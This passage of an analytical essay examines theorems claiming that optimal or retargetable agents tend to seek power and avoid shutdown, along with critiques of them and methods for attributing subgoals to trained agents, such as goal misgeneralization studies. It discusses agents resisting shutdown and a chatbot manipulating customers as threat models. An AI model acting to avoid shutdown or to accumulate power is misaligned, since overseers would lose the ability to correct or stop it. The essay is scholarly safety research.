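(1 − γ) R(wait) + γ max(R(chocolate), R(hug)) > R(candy)

The candy's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability of this is the average of the left-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. Waiting is optimal for half of the reward functions if the agent cares only about the next step (γ = 0), and for 65 per cent of them if γ = 0.9. The share rises to two thirds as γ approaches 1, because in that limit only the final state matters, and two of the three final states lie beyond the waiting state.

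### Exchanging the rewards

These figures assume that the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed. Someone who knew that only candy brought a reward would expect every optimal agent to take it. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds for any distribution, so they compared each reward function with its permutations, the functions that assign the same rewards to different states.

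Suppose the three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Candy has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and a far-sighted agent waits in the other four. "Most reward functions favour waiting" means that, for any three reward values, at least as many of the possible orders favour waiting as favour candy.

The main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. The behaviour of such an agent eventually settles into a long-run pattern, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach. The theorem has two conditions:

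1. Exchanging certain pairs of states turns D′ into part of D. Turner and colleagues then say that D contains a copy of D′.
2. The patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that could be the best one.

Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many permutations make D the better place to end up as make D′ better. If D also contains a pattern outside the copy that is the single best choice under some reward function, then for at least one reward function, more permutations favor D than D′.

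In the candy game, D′ consists of staying with the candy, and D consists of staying with the chocolate or with the friend. Swapping candy and chocolate gives the copy of D′ in D. If a reward function makes candy the best, swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate gives a partner function that makes chocolate the best and so favours waiting. Different functions have different partners, so the functions that favour candy cannot outnumber those that favour waiting.

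The application to shutdown has drawn the most attention. An MDP usually represents being switched off as a single final state. If an agent could settle in any of 100 states, including this one, and their rewards are independent and identically distributed, then being switched off is best under only 1 per cent of reward functions. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the video game Pac-Man. Touching a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while a player that stays alive can settle into thousands of different cycles. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

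A second theorem holds for every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry, in which the copy preserves the whole route to each state, including its timing. The candy game doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can reach the candy and stay there after one step but needs two steps to reach any other lasting outcome.

### When the more powerful state is less often optimal

Turner at first claimed that optimal policies tend to seek power without any such conditions. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the mistake, and he later published a counterexample. In it, an agent at a crossroads can go up to a glade and stay there, or go right to an oasis, continue to a rock, and then choose between some mountains and a house. The oasis has more POWER than the glade because the agent still has a choice to make. But the glade is more likely to be optimal if γ is 0.12 and the chance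 of a reward below x is x², which makes high rewards more common than low ones. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* puts the chance that the glade is optimal at about 91 per cent, though the formula for this example gives only about 51 per cent.

The cause is the shape of the reward distribution, which has a mean of 2/3 but produces a reward above 2/3 56 per cent of the time. The glade offers a single reward for ever, while the route through the oasis gives a weighted average of several, which tends to lie nearer the mean. Optimality probability depends on how often one option beats the other, not on the agent's average return, which determines POWER.

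The key and the door provide another counterexample, this time without a skewed distribution. Each of the four states gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and γ approaches 1. An agent in B without the key can stay there by pushing at the locked door, and it can still reach every other state later. If it picks up the key, it can never put it down, so it can't return to being in B without the key. Pushing at the door therefore leaves the agent with more POWER than fetching the key does. Yet fetching the key is optimal under about 70 per cent of reward functions, because the agent has to do it to settle in any other state.

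Letting the agent put the key down again would not help much, because having the key would then make almost no difference to a far-sighted agent's POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each be reached from the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is close to 0 for a far-sighted agent. So POWER fits a resource like the key rather badly. Turner himself stressed that agents do not preserve their options forever, just as people earn money to spend it.

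### What the definitions leave out

The definition of POWER includes states, transitions, rewards and a discount factor, but nothing about the system that acts. A table whose entry for the start of the candy game is "wait" therefore seeks POWER in exactly the same sense as a planner does, and so does an agent that tosses a coin and happens to wait. In ordinary language, to seek something is to act for the sake of getting it, but the formal phrase only compares two places that actions lead to.

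The definitions also do not describe any one agent's reasons. If an agent's designers reward it only for candy, its optimal policy is to take the candy, even though two thirds of reward functions favour waiting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls this problem motivational inertness. In one of his examples, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it will shut itself down, although many permutations of its values would have made it do something else.

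To derive a prediction from the theorem, one must also assume that the designers could easily have produced one of the permutations instead. This is a claim about how people design and train agents, and the mathematics provides no evidence for or against it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some permutations more likely than others. They add that the permutations without bad incentives may be hard to find.

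POWER also doesn't measure power over other agents, since the agent is alone in its MDP. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies would disempower other agents, and they only conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at others' expense. The theorems have harmless applications too. For example, an optimal robot in a room with a vase tends not to break it at once, because that would remove options. One of Turner's readers suggested that the theory could have been presented as good news, because it shows that optimal agents tend to avoid irreversible changes. Turner answered that such agents do use up their options in the end. In a branching tree with rewards only at its tips, an optimal agent may prefer the branch with the most tips, but it still finishes at a single one.

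### Drawing the states differently

Because the theorems count states or cycles, their results can depend on how someone has divided the world into states. If the candy comes in eight flavours and each counts as a separate final state, there are ten final states, only two of which require waiting. With independent rewards, a far-sighted agent then waits for 20 per cent of reward functions instead of two thirds. A critic argued similarly that if Pac-Man had an astronomical number of distinct "game over" states, most reward functions would favour dying at once.

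Turner replied that we can't simply imagine such states, because the agent's design and the world together fix the MDP. The design determines what the agent can observe and do, and the world determines what happens next. Whether an agent distinguishes so many ways of being dead is therefore a matter of fact, and the agents people actually build do not. Shimi thought this only moved the choice to the design. In a version of Pac-Man with three states (the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after), for example, avoiding the ghost is no longer POWER-seeking. He expected models that balance simplicity against performance to mostly agree, though he could not point to one correct model.

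A chatbot is a harder case. Suppose its state is the entire text of a conversation so far, and the conversation can always continue. Every state then has the same number of continuations, no two conversations lead to the same state, and with independent rewards all states have equal POWER. No message is favoured by most reward functions. But if the chatbot's reward is the money a customer pays, its optimal policy might include messages that manipulate the customer. Turner accepted that a particular reward function could have this effect but denied that this was instrumental convergence, which he took to be a claim about most reward functions. His critic answered that the reward functions people actually write are likely to be short and simple, so reward functions should not all be counted equally.

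Thorstad turns the problem of re-encoding into a dilemma. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state corresponds to harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, designers could remove the danger by offering their agents a Dreamland. Alternatively, we could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and this is also true in the original argument about shutdown.

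The second response seems right to me for any capable agent, if we can speak of the agent's values at all.

A lookup table cannot represent that two states are alike, and an optimal policy treats them alike only if the reward function does. Whether the number of states matters therefore depends on how the agent itself groups the situations it encounters, which the theorems do not cover.

### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

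Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with Turner around 2020, when only the early version of the theorems existed. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent develops. Training on a random reward might well give such goals to a highly intelligent agent that could already make long-term plans but did not yet want anything. But a network trained from random weights would probably get stuck in some mediocre habit and never form a concept of a goal. He thought people focused too much on the first case, even though designers control the rewards the whole time an agent is becoming intelligent.

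Turner agreed that the path of training matters and said he had been discussing optimal policies. Ngo replied that thinking about optimal policies at all was a mistake. The optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have us born with unlimited knowledge, and knowing that doesn't help us predict or change what people do.

Turner defended the approach by arguing that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He also argued that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, so it makes sense to solve the simpler problem first. He admitted that the convergence proofs he had in mind apply to tables, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that there are almost no such proofs for the networks people do use, and that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computation. He added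 that one can understand imperfect agents without knowing the optimal policy. For example, he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world.

Turner compared his method to the physicist's habit of treating a cow as a sphere and adding the real differences later. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different thing altogether. He said an optimal tabular policy is "a cheat sheet" rather than skill at a task, and that the two look similar only in very simple cases. He thought drawing conclusions from such policies was as unsafe as drawing conclusions about intelligence from Block's Blockhead.

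Turner then narrowed his claim to what a very capable agent will not do. He could not predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was sure that Kasparov would not let him checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if most goals are better served by staying switched on, and people can see this, a superintelligent agent should see it too. This is a better argument than the appeal to convergence proofs, but it relies on more than the theorem. We trust Kasparov to avoid the checkmate because he has avoided many similar ones. A trained agent facing shutdown for the first time has no such record, and a lookup table has no row for that situation unless somebody added one.

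Ngo ended with two further reasons for doubt. The first was that instrumental convergence concerns how an agent pursues its learned goals after training, not how it increases its reward during training. The second was that the goals networks learn may be distributed quite differently from reward functions. For instance, if it were very hard for gradient descent to produce a working planner, training might yield agents that follow rules without regard to consequences. These agents could do well on almost any reward function without ever developing convergent goals. Turner accepted that the second point was important, but still doubted that studying the ideal case made anyone reason worse about real ones.

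He later changed his mind. In a note added to one of his own comments, he wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. On 16 May 2023 he also added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought the post's technical claims were correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. He had come to think that a reward changes the network's weights and need not become the network's goal. For example, the network trained at the locked door might go left, right, right without representing the door at all.

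In the same note, Turner suggested that the theorems still apply to utility functions inside an agent that plans, if those functions are defined over the things the agent's own model distinguishes. Suppose a trained network has a model with 100 lasting outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and compares plans by the value it gives to each outcome. By the counting argument, most ways of assigning those values will lead the network to avoid being switched off, unless training has made shutdown attractive. On this reading, the theorems require a planner, so one can no longer ignore what goes on inside the agent, which was the original appeal of studying optimal policies.

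### Retargetability

Turner had begun to move away from optimality before these retractions. The 2021 paper left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work, and his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), devotes a chapter to it. He and Prasad Tadepalli published the same idea in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

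Let f(X | θ) be the probability that some procedure ends with an outcome in the set X, where θ is a setting that somebody can change, such as a utility function. Roughly, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it is more likely to end in A than in B, some permutation of θ makes B more likely than A. If different settings that make A more likely are also matched with different settings that make B more likely, then at least as many permutations of θ favour B as favour A. This is the same argument as the one about exchanging candy and chocolate, but it doesn't require the procedure to be optimal.

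Turner and Tadepalli show this with agents that choose among three outcomes in different ways. Suppose the outcomes in the candy game are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. One agent takes the best outcome, one takes the worst, and a third chooses at random among those worth at least 3.

| Value of candy, chocolate, hug | Takes the best | Takes the worst | Takes any worth at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
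| 10, 5, 0 | candy | hug | candy or chocolate |
| 10, 0, 5 | candy | chocolate | candy or hug |
| 5, 10, 0 | chocolate | hug | candy or chocolate |
| 5, 0, 10 | hug | chocolate | candy or hug |
| 0, 10, 5 | chocolate | candy | chocolate or hug |
| 0, 5, 10 | hug | candy | chocolate or hug |

The first agent waits in four cases out of six, and so does the second, which always picks the outcome with the lowest value. The third waits for certain in two cases and half the time in the others, so it never favours candy. The agents evidently tend to wait because waiting can lead to more outcomes. It would be odd to say that the second agent waits because it wants to keep its options open in order to achieve its goal.

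It is less obvious what θ could be if the finished agent is a fixed table. The table for the locked door has three entries and no setting to change. Only the process that produced it can be retargeted. Value iteration takes a reward function as input, so moving the reward from the door to cell A produces a different table. The theorem then describes the whole range of tables that the process would produce for different rewards, and it gives no reason to say that any one of them aims at anything.

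Retargetability after completion does not separate planners from tables either. An engineer can retarget a finished planner by changing the goal it uses. A table that only looks things up is also retargetable if it has a row for every combination of instruction and state, because the engineer can change the instruction.

Whether a training process is retargetable is an open question in each case. If Ngo's randomly initialised network stayed stuck in the same mediocre habit whatever the reward, the process that trained it would not be retargetable. Similarly, an agent that began by always pushing at the locked door and never tried anything else would stay there whether the reward lay in A or beyond the door. The better a training method is at producing whatever its designers reward, the more closely it fits the theorem's condition. This makes the result more relevant to trained agents than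 the theorems about optimal policies were, but its subject is further from the agent's own subgoals.

### Goals that fit the training

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) took up Ngo's point about learned goals more directly. They define a training-compatible goal set, which contains all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They put the agent in a new situation where it can either allow itself to be shut down or avoid it. Training constrained the agent's values only for the states it covered, so many assignments of value to the new states remain possible. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

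For example, suppose an agent must choose between being switched off and nine other lasting outcomes, none of which occurred in training. If its training provides no information about their relative value and every ranking is equally likely, a far-sighted agent has a 90% chance of preferring one of the other nine outcomes to being switched off.

This answers part of Ngo's objection, since the proof concerns goals an agent could have learned, not arbitrary reward functions. The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that training does not favour particular goals within the compatible set, but designers who trained an agent to accept being switched off would be trying to favour some of those goals over others. The second is that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it in new situations. A lookup table that had earned the same rewards would have no entry for a new situation,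 so the theorem would not apply to its behaviour there. Like Turner's revised view, the result applies to agents in which something like a goal already guides behaviour beyond training.

### Useful and pursued

Even if power would be useful to such an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent would pursue it. Gallow and Thorstad both separate these two parts of Bostrom's statement, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

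A complete reward function would include these scruples, and the robbery would then not be optimal. This supports Thorstad's objection to the counting argument, which treats a reward function with scruples as one permutation among many. His point is that nearly all the agents people build may have some scruples.

Thorstad also distinguishes both claims from a third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments that AI is an existential risk depend on this stronger claim, but he thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues suggest only that an agent will resist being switched off. That answers the objection that people could simply turn off an agent that was trying to disempower them, but it does not show that an agent would try. An agent whose goal is to save the whales or drink green tea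 may also seek a better position from which to achieve it.

According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds in his formal work that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping options open. Gallow doubts that this would lead them to disempower people, because doing so could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also notes that an agent may tend to preserve its options without tending to make them as secure as possible. Such an agent might decline to shut itself down but take no steps to stop others from shutting it down.

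Thorstad's evidence about actual systems is weaker than his logical points. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the ground that its aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He takes this to show that language models are less likely than simpler systems to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. The answer shows that the model can produce the right consideration when someone asks. But a single reply cannot establish whether that consideration would guide the model's actions if it could carry out such a plan and nobody had raised the question.

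## When a trained agent can be said to have a subgoal

The table for the locked door sends the agent left, right and right. These moves are optimal if the only reward is for going through the door. They are also optimal if the only reward is for picking up the key, because the first move collects it and the later moves make no difference. The agent therefore behaves the same way whether the key is a means or the end.

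### Many rewards for one policy

A reward for the door explains all three moves, while a reward for the key alone explains only the first. This favors the door as the explanation, but the agent may care about both. If going through the door gives a reward of 1 and picking up the key gives a reward of x, then left, right, right is the only optimal policy for every x above −0.81. An agent with x = 5 wants the key mainly for its own sake. One with x = 0 wants it purely as a means to reach the door, and one with x = −0.5 dislikes picking it up but does so to reach the door.

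Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for rewards R that the agent gets on arriving in a state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

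Here P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, P_a contains those for an agent that takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that the agent cannot gain by deviating from the policy once and then following it again. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving beyond the door, r for each arrival in A, and 0 for arriving in B. With γ = 0.9, the table is optimal for every r from −0.81 to 0.09. The agent would do better to avoid A if r were below that range, and to stay in A if r were above it.

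A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies the condition for every policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses an assumption that can exclude this trivial answer, which is that the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. Under this assumption, an agent that cared about nothing would sometimes push at the locked door, and an agent that cared only about the key would wander about after picking it up. The assumption does not exclude an agent that cares about both the key and the door.

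Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour does not determine the reward. The first is a harmless change of units. In a problem without an end, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each never changes what is optimal. The second is that reward functions that differ by more than their units may make the same actions optimal in the one environment observed. If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of environments is enough to recover the reward, apart from its units and the trivial case of an agent that cares about nothing.

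An observer can also learn about an agent's reward by seeing how it acts under two discount factors, which set how much it cares about the future. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show what the observer can learn this way when the agent chooses partly at random. In the locked-door example, if every arrival in A brings a reward of 0.05, an optimal agent leaves A for the door when γ = 0.9 but stays in A forever when γ = 0.99.

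Amin and Singh's method assumes that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, but a lookup table does not. Suppose the experimenter unlocks the door. A planner that values only reaching the door goes straight through, while one that also values picking up the key goes left if that value, x, is more than 0.19. The table goes left too. Because the test cannot distinguish a fixed habit from a final goal, an experimenter who assumed the table was acting optimally would conclude that it values the key for its own sake, at 0.19 or more, although it was never rewarded for the key.

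### Three standards

People may mean at least three different things when they say that an agent has a subgoal.

Under the route standard, a state is a subgoal if the agent regularly passes through it on the way to what the agent achieves. The dependence standard also requires the agent to stop seeking the state when it no longer serves the goal. The plan standard requires the agent to have an internal plan that includes the state as a means and determines what the agent does.

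Suppose a network has learned this heuristic: if a locked door is in view and the agent has no key, go to the key; otherwise, go to the door. The network does not predict what the key will do.

| | Table | Learned heuristic | Planner with an up-to-date model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key on the way to the door | yes | yes | yes |
| Leaves the key when the door is unlocked | no | yes | yes |
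| Leaves the key when a second, open door appears beside the locked one | no | no | yes |
| Has an inner plan in which the key is a means | no | no | yes |

The route standard is the easiest to apply, and the theorems about POWER use something close to it, since in them an action counts as POWER-seeking because of where it leads. But the standard counts too many things as subgoals. A train passenger passes through every station on the line, and few of those stations are subgoals of the journey. The standard also supports predictions only about situations like those already observed, though that is enough for some purposes, such as deciding where to put a camera.

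The dependence standard requires an experiment, like the devaluation tests on animals. The result supports predictions about changes similar to those tested. This range can be narrow. The heuristic, for example, passes when the door is unlocked but fails when a second door stands open. A large enough lookup table can also pass any particular test. Saying which changes an agent responds to is therefore clearer than saying only that it passes.

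An agent's pursuit of a subgoal may also depend only partly on how useful the subgoal is. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents in a small world where collecting apples earned rewards, being caught by monsters lost points, and shields gave protection from the monsters. In longer tests, an agent trained on 25-step episodes shifted somewhat from shields to apples, but less than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

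An agent can meet the plan standard but fail a test of dependence. For example, if a planner's model wrongly represents an unlocked door as locked, the planner will still fetch the key as a means in its plan. It will stop once its model is corrected, while an agent using the lookup table will keep fetching the key. Of the three standards, only the plan standard supports predictions about untested kinds of change, provided the observer knows the agent's model and goal. If the key is missing, for instance, a planner may fetch a crowbar from the next room instead.

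This standard is also the hardest to check. Researchers have come closest to doing so with the Sokoban networks, where adding one later step to the inner map changed the agent's first push. In some chess positions, a network's learned preferences seem to override the result of its look-ahead, so finding a plan in a network does not show that the plan determines its move.

In ordinary speech, something seems to count as an agent's subgoal only if the agent's pursuit of it depends on whether it helps reach a further goal. If someone kept fetching the key to a door they could see was open, we would doubt that they were fetching it to get through.

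### Agents and devices

Some researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's intentional stance. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal and the assumption that it mostly takes the best actions for that goal. The observer makes a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals, and computes how probable each list makes the observed actions:

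M_d = Σ w_d × d(actions | observations)

M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(actions | observations)

The first sum runs over devices d and the second over goals u. The policy π_u pursues the goal u with occasional errors, and the weights w within each list add up to 1. If the two kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the locked-door example, suppose the devices are the eight possible tables, all equally likely, and the two goals, also equally likely, are getting through the door and staying in A. For simplicity, assume that agents make no errors. After left, right, right, only one table fits, so M_d = 1/8. Only the goal of getting through the door fits, so M_g = 1/2, and the probability that the system is an agent is 80 per cent. Watching the same three moves again leaves it at 80 per cent, because the remaining table and the remaining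 goal both predict them with certainty. But if the system also goes right from cell C, a new starting position, the probability rises to about 89 per cent, because half of the tables that fitted the earlier moves specify left there.

These figures also depend on the lists. If there are eight equally likely goals and only one fits the three moves, the probability that an agent made those moves is 50 per cent. With sixteen goals, it is 33 per cent.

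Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. A device chose its move from its previous move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different lookup tables. In the following table, a lower number means that the path is more probable under that explanation.

| Path | Device, −ln M_d | Agent, −ln M_g | Better explanation |
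|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with 92 per cent |

The difference of 6.85 for the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1. The path to the blue balloon is roundabout, but it still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would seldom get there. On another path, the triangle first headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. That path looked like an agent's only if the observer allowed for a change of goal partway.

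The result shows which description fits better, but not how the system works. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network only reacts to the current position, yet it is very natural to describe it as having a goal. The description "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. The contrast between the two descriptions also weakens if the devices include every possible computer program, since some of those programs are planners. Orseau and colleagues suggest assigning lower probability to slow programs, which reduces this problem.

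Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to define goal misgeneralisation. An agent's goal misgeneralises if the agent earns little reward in a new environment but M_g is still larger than M_d there, which means it is competently pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded. To check the definition, they constructed paths on a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met one memorised route.

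A large table could also score 0.9999. If it had a row for every square, giving the next step on a shortest path to the old goal, it would produce exactly the same movements. Its score would be a reason to expect it to move towards the old goal from any square on the grid, but not to expect it to find a way round a new wall.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The system need not be good at pursuing the goal. For each level of success, they take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision, this policy chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the expected utility of the action and β measures how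 reliably the system chooses better actions over worse ones. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π in an MDP is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the decisions, π_β is the model policy, and n is the number of available actions.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best β is ln 2, which makes the model policy also choose the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

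Suppose the episode at the locked door lasts three steps. Only one of the eight possible sequences of moves reaches the door in time, so the goal of getting through predicts all three moves, and the policy scores ln 8, or 2.08. A utility function that depends only on having the key after the first step predicts the first move but does no better than chance on the other two, so the policy scores ln 2, or 0.69. There is therefore more evidence for the door as the goal than for the key alone. But the policy also scores 2.08 with a utility function that rewards both, and the lookup table and the planner get the same scores in every case.

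MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why means are so hard to tell from ends. Let D be some decisions, T a later outcome, and S a set of variables between them, such that anyone who knows S learns nothing more about T from the decisions. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

Here the utility may be any function of T on the left and any function of S on the right. The system therefore appears at least as directed at the means as at the end. For instance, the agent's first two moves affect whether it gets through the door only by determining where it is and whether it has the key. The goals "being in B with the key after two moves" and "getting through the door on the third" both predict these moves perfectly and score 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues call such means pseudo-terminal goals.

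The solution is to vary the circumstances so that the means is useful only some of the time. Suppose the door is unlocked in half of the episodes, and consider only the first move. An agent that fetches the key only when the door is locked scores 0 with respect to having the key, since it goes left half the time and the utility doesn't depend on the lock. It scores 0.69 with respect to reaching the door as soon as possible. An agent that always goes left, toward the key, scores 0.69 with respect to having the key. This test is a numerical version of the dependence standard and has the same weakness, because the lookup table's habit of going left again looks like a desire for the key.

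MacDermott and colleagues describe two limits of MEG that are especially relevant to subgoals. The score covers only the situations the system actually meets, so it need not predict behaviour elsewhere. It also depends on which variables the observer chooses. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the chosen variables are its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. But the score may be misleadingly low if the system is directed at something the observer did not measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the amount of evidence that a set of variables provides about whether the system is goal-directed.

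### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard think this dependence on the observer is more fundamental. In one of their variations on the mouse example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it walks. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole then behaves no differently from one that moves at random. A measure of evidence can score this case 0, because the behaviour provides no evidence either way. But we cannot determine from that score whether the mouse has the goal, which is what Rajcic and Søgaard are asking.

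If two mice are looking for the same cheese and one walks away from it, the other cannot tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A model of one mouse in an otherwise passive world leaves out this kind of reasoning about another agent, but models in which each mouse reasons about the other soon become too large to compute.

They do not think looking inside the system is enough either, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tried to identify each network's task from its weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the networks were linear, so multiplying out each one's weights shows directly how it sorts its inputs. The failure shows that raw weights are a poor input for such a classifier, not that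 the networks contain no information about their tasks. Sorting points into two classes is also a weak example of having a goal.

Their point about the content of goals is harder to answer. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it represents only something yellow, so its inner states alone may not determine what it is looking for. In a similar case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether its goal was the colour or the shape.

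In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah raised the related worry that ascribing a goal may partly reflect how little the observer knows. The program OpenAI Five, for example, learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Someone who knows only that it tries to win expects it to respond well to any trick, but an observer who knows how it trained can predict that it will cope badly with tricks it never met in self-play, such as an opponent who stands still to turn invisible.

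Rajcic and Søgaard seem right that no measure can identify a system's goal without a choice of variables and of possible goals. But how the agent behaves doesn't depend on anyone's choice of model. Two observers with different lists of goals can both check whether it still goes left after somebody unlocks the door. They do have to choose which of many such facts to sum up with the word "subgoal".

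### Clean and messy goal-directedness

An agent's aims may also not divide sharply into means and ends. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith describes two ways a system could be goal-directed. In a clean system, the goal is separate from everything that serves it, such as the model of the world and the ability to reason about means. If someone replaced the goal, the same machinery would pursue the new one. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in particular circumstances. This makes it much harder to tell which parts are final goals, subgoals, beliefs or skills.

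Carlsmith regards this as a spectrum and places people somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but someone may also take a cookie from a jar without having wanted one before walking past it. A person may live by the rule that honesty is the best policy and never calculate when honesty is useful. They may have learned the rule because honesty usually worked, and still follow it when it doesn't, so it would be odd to insist that honesty must be either a means or an end for them.

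He expects messy goal-directedness to persist even in quite advanced AI, because rules of thumb are fast. A bond trader with the right instincts may do better than one who reasons about every trade, although those instincts would fail in another market. He also notes that messy systems, such as people, can be dangerous.

In a clean system, an investigator who could read the goal and the plan could apply the plan standard directly. In a messy one, dependence may be the best standard available, and whether the agent has a subgoal may vary by situation. Carlsmith says the usual arguments about convergent subgoals require agents to have goals in a sense that allows strategic reasoning about means. He thinks researchers may be wrong to assume that networks they do not understand have such goals, and he counts this among the likelier ways that discussion of AI alignment as a whole could be misguided.

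### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the locked-door example. Their agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, but picking up a key earned none. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test mazes this ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless.

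The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes, instead of opening the remaining chests, it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

Keys were a subgoal in training by the route standard, because the agent needed them to open chests. The agent failed the dependence standard in the test mazes, because it kept seeking keys that served no purpose. Langosco and colleagues say it learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest training may have favoured this aim because the agent came across keys more often than it was rewarded for chests.

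The behaviour fits at least three accounts. The agent may value keys for their own sake. It may have a habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key. Or it may plan to open chests, but with a world model in which keys are always scarce. Its interest in the pictures in the corner of the screen counts somewhat against the last account, since an agent that planned to use the keys should notice that it never gets any there, but this does not settle whether the agent has a habit or a final goal. Langosco and colleagues' evidence about this agent comes from its behaviour, so the plan standard remains untested.

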